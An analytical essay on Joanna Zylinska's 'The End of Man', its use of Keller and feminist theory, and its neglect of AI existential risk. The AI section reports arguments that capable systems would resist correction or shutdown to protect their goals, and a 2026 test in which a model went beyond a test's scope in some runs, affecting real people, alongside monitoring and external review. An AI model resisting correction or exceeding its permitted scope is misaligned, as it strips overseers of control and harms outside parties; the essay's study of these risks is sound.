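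The book does not really support the accusation. Zylinska takes the phrase "the promise of fullness" from Laclau and treats it as an impossible fantasy. She draws on Mouffe to explain how centrist consensus helps demagogues. She uses both theorists to diagnose right-wing populism and never recommends a left-wing one. She describes the populist "people" as "the multiplicity of Man", which is close to Rivera's view.

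However, Rivera had noticed a real gap in Zylinska's argument. Mouffe's diagnosis implies that somebody has to organise the real choice that voters lack. Zylinska accepts the diagnosis and wants "political struggle" with the populists, but she moves on to male suicide, and later to Tsing's mushroom pickers, without saying who would carry out that struggle.

In her reply, Zylinska denied that the only options were populism and intellectual arrogance. She found the belief that "the people" are good at heart somewhat messianic, and said that they are not a single body and are far easier to steer, through social media, than in Laclau and Mouffe's day. She agreed with Rivera that populism as an answer to every problem is a "phantom of masculinity". Her example was the British general election, held the next day, in which Labour ended fourteen years of Conservative government. She had wanted a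 change for eight years and was delighted, but she attributed it to a complex mix of causes rather than to a people rising up.

Zylinska told Rivera that the "people" of Twitter, now X, were vulgar, violent and horrible. The remark shows that she is not a populist. It is also harsher about the public than she was in the book, and the centrists she criticised there might have said the same.

### What Zylinska changed in Keller's idea

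Catherine Keller's theology includes groups of people who act, which Rivera found missing. Keller thinks apocalyptic stories have encouraged revolutions as well as reaction, and Zylinska quotes her remark that the American right has harnessed the "revolutionary horsepower of apocalypse". But Zylinska mostly uses this to explain the backlash. Her own counterapocalypse parodies the end of the world as "the Armageddon for the White Man", and she says little about believers who used the Book of Revelation to oppose an empire.

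Keller has always been ambivalent about that book. Theopolis Institute's *Apocalypse Against Empire* (2016) summarises her argument in *God and Power* that apocalyptic vision began as a conquered people's response to Babylon, became a code for resisting Rome, and later inspired an imperial Christianity. She also finds that book full of contempt for the feminine.

Keller has grown more sympathetic to Revelation over time. In Canopy Forum's *Facing Apocalypse* (2022), she says that when she wrote *Apocalypse Now and Then* she was "only begrudgingly attentive" to Revelation's attack on Roman colonialism and global trade. The preface to her later book is warmer about the ancient world. In *Facing Apocalypse*, Keller recalls communities that cared for strangers and teachers who denounced oppression and announced the renewal of the earth. Zylinska cites only the 1996 book, so she borrowed the counter-apocalypse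 from Keller's work at the time when Keller was most suspicious of Revelation.

Keller also works within the tradition. According to National Catholic Reporter's *Theologian Catherine Keller sees a path from apocalypse to transformation*, she denies that "apocalypse" means the end times and reinterprets a line of St Paul's as being about "the time that remains". Zylinska keeps the usual meaning and makes fun of it.

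Keller still uses the vocabulary that Parrini missed. In a lecture abstract on the University of Mainz website, she describes feminist theology as undoing the "patriarchal divinization of masculine identity" and asks whether a "post-patriarchal theology" joined to a relational view of the cosmos could help heal the planet. Zylinska shares the relational view but would probably distrust the hope of healing, since she tells her readers to give up on peaceful coexistence and settle for "good-enough" worlds.

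Zylinska dropped the theology, which made the counterapocalypse available to readers with no interest in scripture and gave her a sharp way to mock secular prophets. But she also lost Keller's communities and teachers. She replaces them with a self already entangled with others, and it is harder to see how such a self would organise anything.

### Uses in feminist theory

Feminist theorists have drawn on Zylinska's work more than they have disputed it. Walton discusses only her earlier book, *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene*, and agrees with its complaint that theorists like to build grand pictures of reality and present them as the world itself. But Walton finds Stacy Alaimo's "transcorporeality", an account of how substances move between bodies and places, more useful in practice because it can trace injustices such as industrial run-off and chemical poisoning that are otherwise too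 dispersed to follow.

Karkulehto, Koistinen and Ugron (2022) make the fullest use of *The End of Man*, in *Planetary activism at the end of the world*. They count Zylinska among the thinkers who want an end to Man and not to humanity, and take up her phrase "planetary messianism" for the belief that Man will rise above the mess he made and save everyone. They also read her beside the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, whom Zylinska does not cite. Wynter's Man is *homo oeconomicus*, a Western bourgeois model of the human that lives by accumulation, which colonisers forced on the rest of the planet as if it were humanity itself. Reading the two together improves Zylinska's argument, because Wynter offers a history of how one kind of man came to stand for everybody, while Zylinska mostly asserts her claim about the universal human, with quotations from Claire Colebrook.

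Karkulehto and colleagues then stretch Zylinska's term by suggesting that Patricia MacCormack's *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), which proposes human extinction out of compassion for other species, could perhaps also be "a radical feminist counterapocalypse". They question her proposal, asking why everyone should disappear when a dominant few did most of the damage. The label is doubtful too, because Zylinska wants to break the habit of thinking in final endings and MacCormack proposes one. Applying the term to both books leaves it meaning little more than a feminist book about the end of humanity.

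Karkulehto and colleagues' reading of the poet Alexis Pauline Gumbs is closer to Zylinska and more concrete. In *Undrowned* (2020), Gumbs recalls that the oil of Caribbean monk seals greased the machinery of the plantations. In this example, human and animal lives are entangled, and it is clear who profited. Karkulehto and colleagues hope that such writing can encourage people to consume less, build communities of mutual care and protest in public, though they admit that it does not automatically change anyone's thinking. These suggestions are vague, but they offer Rivera examples of what a person might do after accepting that everyone is vulnerable.

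## What the book says about AI risk, and what it leaves out

*The End of Man* discusses artificial intelligence only briefly, and mostly as a glamorous prospect. Zylinska introduces it at the start as a means to "an actual upgrade of humans to the status of gods", one of the two technological escapes she criticises. She hardly mentions that AI might be dangerous, although several of the people she writes about had been warning that it might be.

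### From cyborgs to superintelligence

Zylinska treats Silicon Valley's interest in AI, along with research into human enhancement and ageing, as a revival of the cyborg ideas of the 1980s. She mentions superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human kind, in the passage on Hawking and the legend of the pure mind, where she discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil as another teller of that legend. As she describes it, Kurzweil's theory of the "singularity" predicts an explosion of superintelligence that will merge with the human mind "or even take over". She does not ask what a takeover would involve.

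Zylinska's 2018 blog post connects AI more closely with the book's main subject. She noted that robots and androids were returning to the screen, in *Altered Carbon* and *Blade Runner 2049*, and suggested that this was a response, perhaps unacknowledged, to climate change, dwindling resources and species extinction. She also punned on "AI" as "Anthropocene Imperative", a call to respond to these crises while there is still time.

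Zylinska was more direct in her interview with The Believer. Technologists present AI as a future superintelligence that will transcend humanity, she said, and then give themselves the task of making sure it doesn't want to wipe "us" out. This makes them "both creators and saviors". Meanwhile, she said, "far less godlike" uses of AI were spreading around the world, such as automation that deskills large groups of workers and a global surveillance system built on data that people willingly upload.

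### The simulation argument

In the book, Zylinska gives more space to the idea that we live in a computer simulation than to any idea about AI. She reports that Musk and Sam Altman, whom she identifies as a chairman of OpenAI, had embraced the simulation idea. She calls it a new kind of escape, "time travel without relocation or expense".

The argument behind it is more cautious than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, tries to show that at least one of three statements is true:

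1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives to become "posthuman", by which he means having most of the technology that physical laws allow.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs many detailed simulations of people like its ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in such a simulation.

The reasoning is mostly counting. Let P be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, I the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history does, the share of human-like minds living in simulations is:

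(P × I × N) ÷ (P × I × N + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes able to run simulations of its ancestors (P), that one in a hundred of those is interested in doing so (I), and that each interested one runs a million (N). Then P × I × N is 100, and the simulated share is 100 out of 101, or about 99 per cent. For the share to fall below ten per cent with the same N, fewer than one civilisation in nine million could be both able and interested. Bostrom expects N to be enormous. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. He adds that people with no evidence about which kind of mind they are should match their confidence to the share, so in this example they should be about 99 per cent sure that they are simulated.

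Bostrom's argument takes as given substrate independence, the idea that minds can run on any suitable material, so that the right program on silicon chips could have experiences just as a brain does. Anyone who denies this can reject the argument without estimating the number of simulations. If computers cannot have experiences, even a million simulations contain no minds, so the simulated share of minds is zero and a person who is having an experience is not in a simulation.

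Zylinska comes close to this reply. Drawing on critical posthumanism, she describes life as a process across a whole organism, or even clusters of organisms, and rejects the idea that it could pass unchanged from a body to a computer. But she describes Bostrom's assumption as a belief about life, when it is about minds. She also objects mainly to the transfer, and Bostrom's simulated people need not have been transferred from bodies. To block his argument, she would have to say that even a simulation of a brain down to its individual synapses would feel nothing. She doesn't go that far, and she allows that future experiments with simulation and consciousness may surprise us.

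She also criticizes the simulation idea as a salvation story that flatters the rich. Even if this were correct, it would not affect the counting in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom compares the simulators to gods, and says that some readers may find the religious analogies "amusing or thought-provoking". It is also hard to see how the argument could comfort a billionaire, who if simulated would be as much at the simulators' mercy as anybody else. Bostrom imagines the simulators editing the brains of people who notice a mistake.

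Zylinska quotes the possibility that civilisations like ours die out early but does not discuss it further, which is odd for a book about human extinction. Bostrom thinks the most natural interpretation is that some powerful new technology destroys us, and he gives self-replicating nanobots as an example.

### The case for expecting harm

*The End of Man* appeared four years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on how AI could threaten humanity, but the only work by Bostrom in Zylinska's notes and bibliography is his simulation paper. Hawking and Musk had also warned publicly about AI, but she quotes them on leaving Earth. One could therefore object that she criticises Silicon Valley's stories about AI without engaging the technical reasons for fearing it. This objection comes from comparing her text with the literature on AI risk, not from a published critic.

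Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out those reasons in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They begin with the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he could not eat. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal might likewise pursue it very well and produce something nobody wanted.

Its makers would then try to switch it off or change its goal. But a system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, gather resources and stop others from changing that goal, because doing so makes the goal more likely to be achieved. A capable system might therefore resist correction even if it didn't value its own survival. If it had also improved itself until it could plan better than its makers, they might never regain control.

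The argument about AI risk concerns a system that harms people in the course of doing its job, and it doesn't require the system to hate them. Zylinska described the concern differently when she told The Believer that technologists see the task as making AI "benevolent rather than malicious", though some people do talk that way. The closest thing in her book to such a system is Stengers's Gaia, which is indifferent to human plans.

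Neither the text nor the notes of *The End of Man* mentions the risk that AI systems could have the wrong goals or resist correction. Zylinska also leaves out the danger that people will use AI to make weapons. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of researchers who easily repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

She could have disputed the case about wrong goals at several points. It depends, for instance, on the assumptions that a machine could make itself much more intelligent in a fairly short time and that great intelligence can be combined with any goal. Swoboda and colleagues say there is hardly any rigorous published criticism of this kind, and name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception.

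### Form, effects and truth

A defender of Zylinska could reply that she set out to examine the form of apocalyptic stories and their effects on audiences, not to judge whether the forecast of an AI catastrophe is true. A warning may follow the plot of Revelation and frighten its audience into doing nothing, and still be correct. On this defence, a reader who wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is would need another source.

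Much of Zylinska's wording supports this. She says she is concerned "first and foremost" with the "unspoken anxieties, desires, and fantasies" behind the prophecy of the end of man, and that she will follow ideas through journalism, industry stories and religious belief more than through philosophy.

But she doesn't always keep to those limits. She wants to challenge the "widespread belief" that salvation will come from elsewhere, which only makes sense if she thinks the belief is mistaken. She responds to Harari's confidence in human survival by remarking that rats, cockroaches and microbes will "most likely prove him wrong". She also disputes that life can be separated from its material, which is a claim about what the world is like. So Zylinska does judge whether the promises of rescue are true. She makes no such judgement about the danger from AI, and readers who think she has refuted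 it have drawn their own conclusion.

Zylinska's view of AI risk is less clear in the blog post. She lists "the threats to the human species posed by AI" alongside the climate catastrophe as one of several current crises. But she also calls the idea of AI replacing us a prophecy and links it to anxieties about the planet. That may well be right about films, but to explain why researchers worry, she would need to argue that their stated reasons are bad, since fears are sometimes justified. She replied to Roberts about climate denial but gave no similar assurance about AI in that interview.

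A story's form can have some bearing on whether to believe it. If people in Silicon Valley expect superintelligence partly because they have inherited a religious story, others should give their confidence less weight and examine their arguments more closely.

A story can also affect whether it comes true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors act on a false rumour of bankruptcy and ruin a sound bank. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to alter its course too, by mobilising people for and against it, and thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from the mere expectation of advanced AI. If so, anyone forecasting AI needs to study the stories people tell about it, as Zylinska does. But a bank run works because a bank depends on what its depositors believe. Beliefs can speed up or slow down the building of a dangerous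 AI system, but how that system responds to an order to stop will depend on how it works.

### Present harms and future ones

In The Believer, Zylinska contrasted godlike talk with the harm already under way. This contrast has since become a common criticism of people who warn about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Distraction Argument. In the version they reconstruct, such warnings drive investment in AI, let executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, and keep companies and politicians focused on the future at the expense of people whom AI harms now.

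Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth better than fear does. Executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

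Their own evidence is rather thin. They rely on a blog post by Erich Grunewald, which draws partly on Google search trends, and on a handful of political decisions. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. They concede that there may be some trade-offs between present and future risks. But even if the warnings were a serious distraction, that would not be evidence that the forecast is false.

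Zylinska's remark about creators and saviours is more convincing. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and resources they already had. Zylinska would probably agree, but she objects that the story makes this power look like a public service. Her objection doesn't fit everyone who tells the story, however. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely, which suggests he wasn't trying to present himself as its saviour.

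Her account of Man might have helped with a problem that Swoboda and colleagues leave open. They find Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one", more promising than trying to switch off a superintelligence later. But they doubt that competing companies would hold back, since no leading laboratory joined the pause. Zylinska associates Man with competition and overreach, and firms that each refuse to stop first are a fair example, although an economist could explain their behaviour without referring to masculinity.

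Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the division between present harms and future catastrophe. Her "decisive" hypothesis is that catastrophe would come from a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She illustrates the second with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. In this scenario, mass surveillance has also spread to democracies, where people watch what they say in case somebody is listening.

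This scenario includes both of the "less godlike" harms Zylinska named, to workers and to privacy. If Kasirzadeh is right, these harms are one way an existential catastrophe could happen, so nobody has to choose between worrying about them and worrying about extinction. Her thought experiment shows how such harms might add up, but not how likely that is.

Kasirzadeh's distinction also helps to show where Zylinska's criticism of apocalyptic form applies. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". This is a clear example of what Keller calls the apocalypse habit. The accumulative version of existential catastrophe is closer to the stories of collapse that Zylinska was discussing by 2026.

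Jedlička complains that the people in Kasirzadeh's scenario offer no meaningful opposition. Her feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas workers have in fact resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Zylinska would probably agree with this criticism, since she told The Believer that the coming together of protest movements was "a source of hope".

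### Tests of real systems

When Zylinska was writing, the argument that AI might pursue the wrong goals relied heavily on imaginary machines, but researchers can now draw on tests of real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These actions were far from causing extinction, but they are evidence of how a capable system pursues a task, which an analysis of apocalyptic stories cannot provide.

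Outside reviewers also examine what the companies say about such risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one such review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They ran no tests of their own and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. This arrangement is close to what Zylinska meant by "both creators and saviors", because the company supplied the evidence about its own product and could veto the review.
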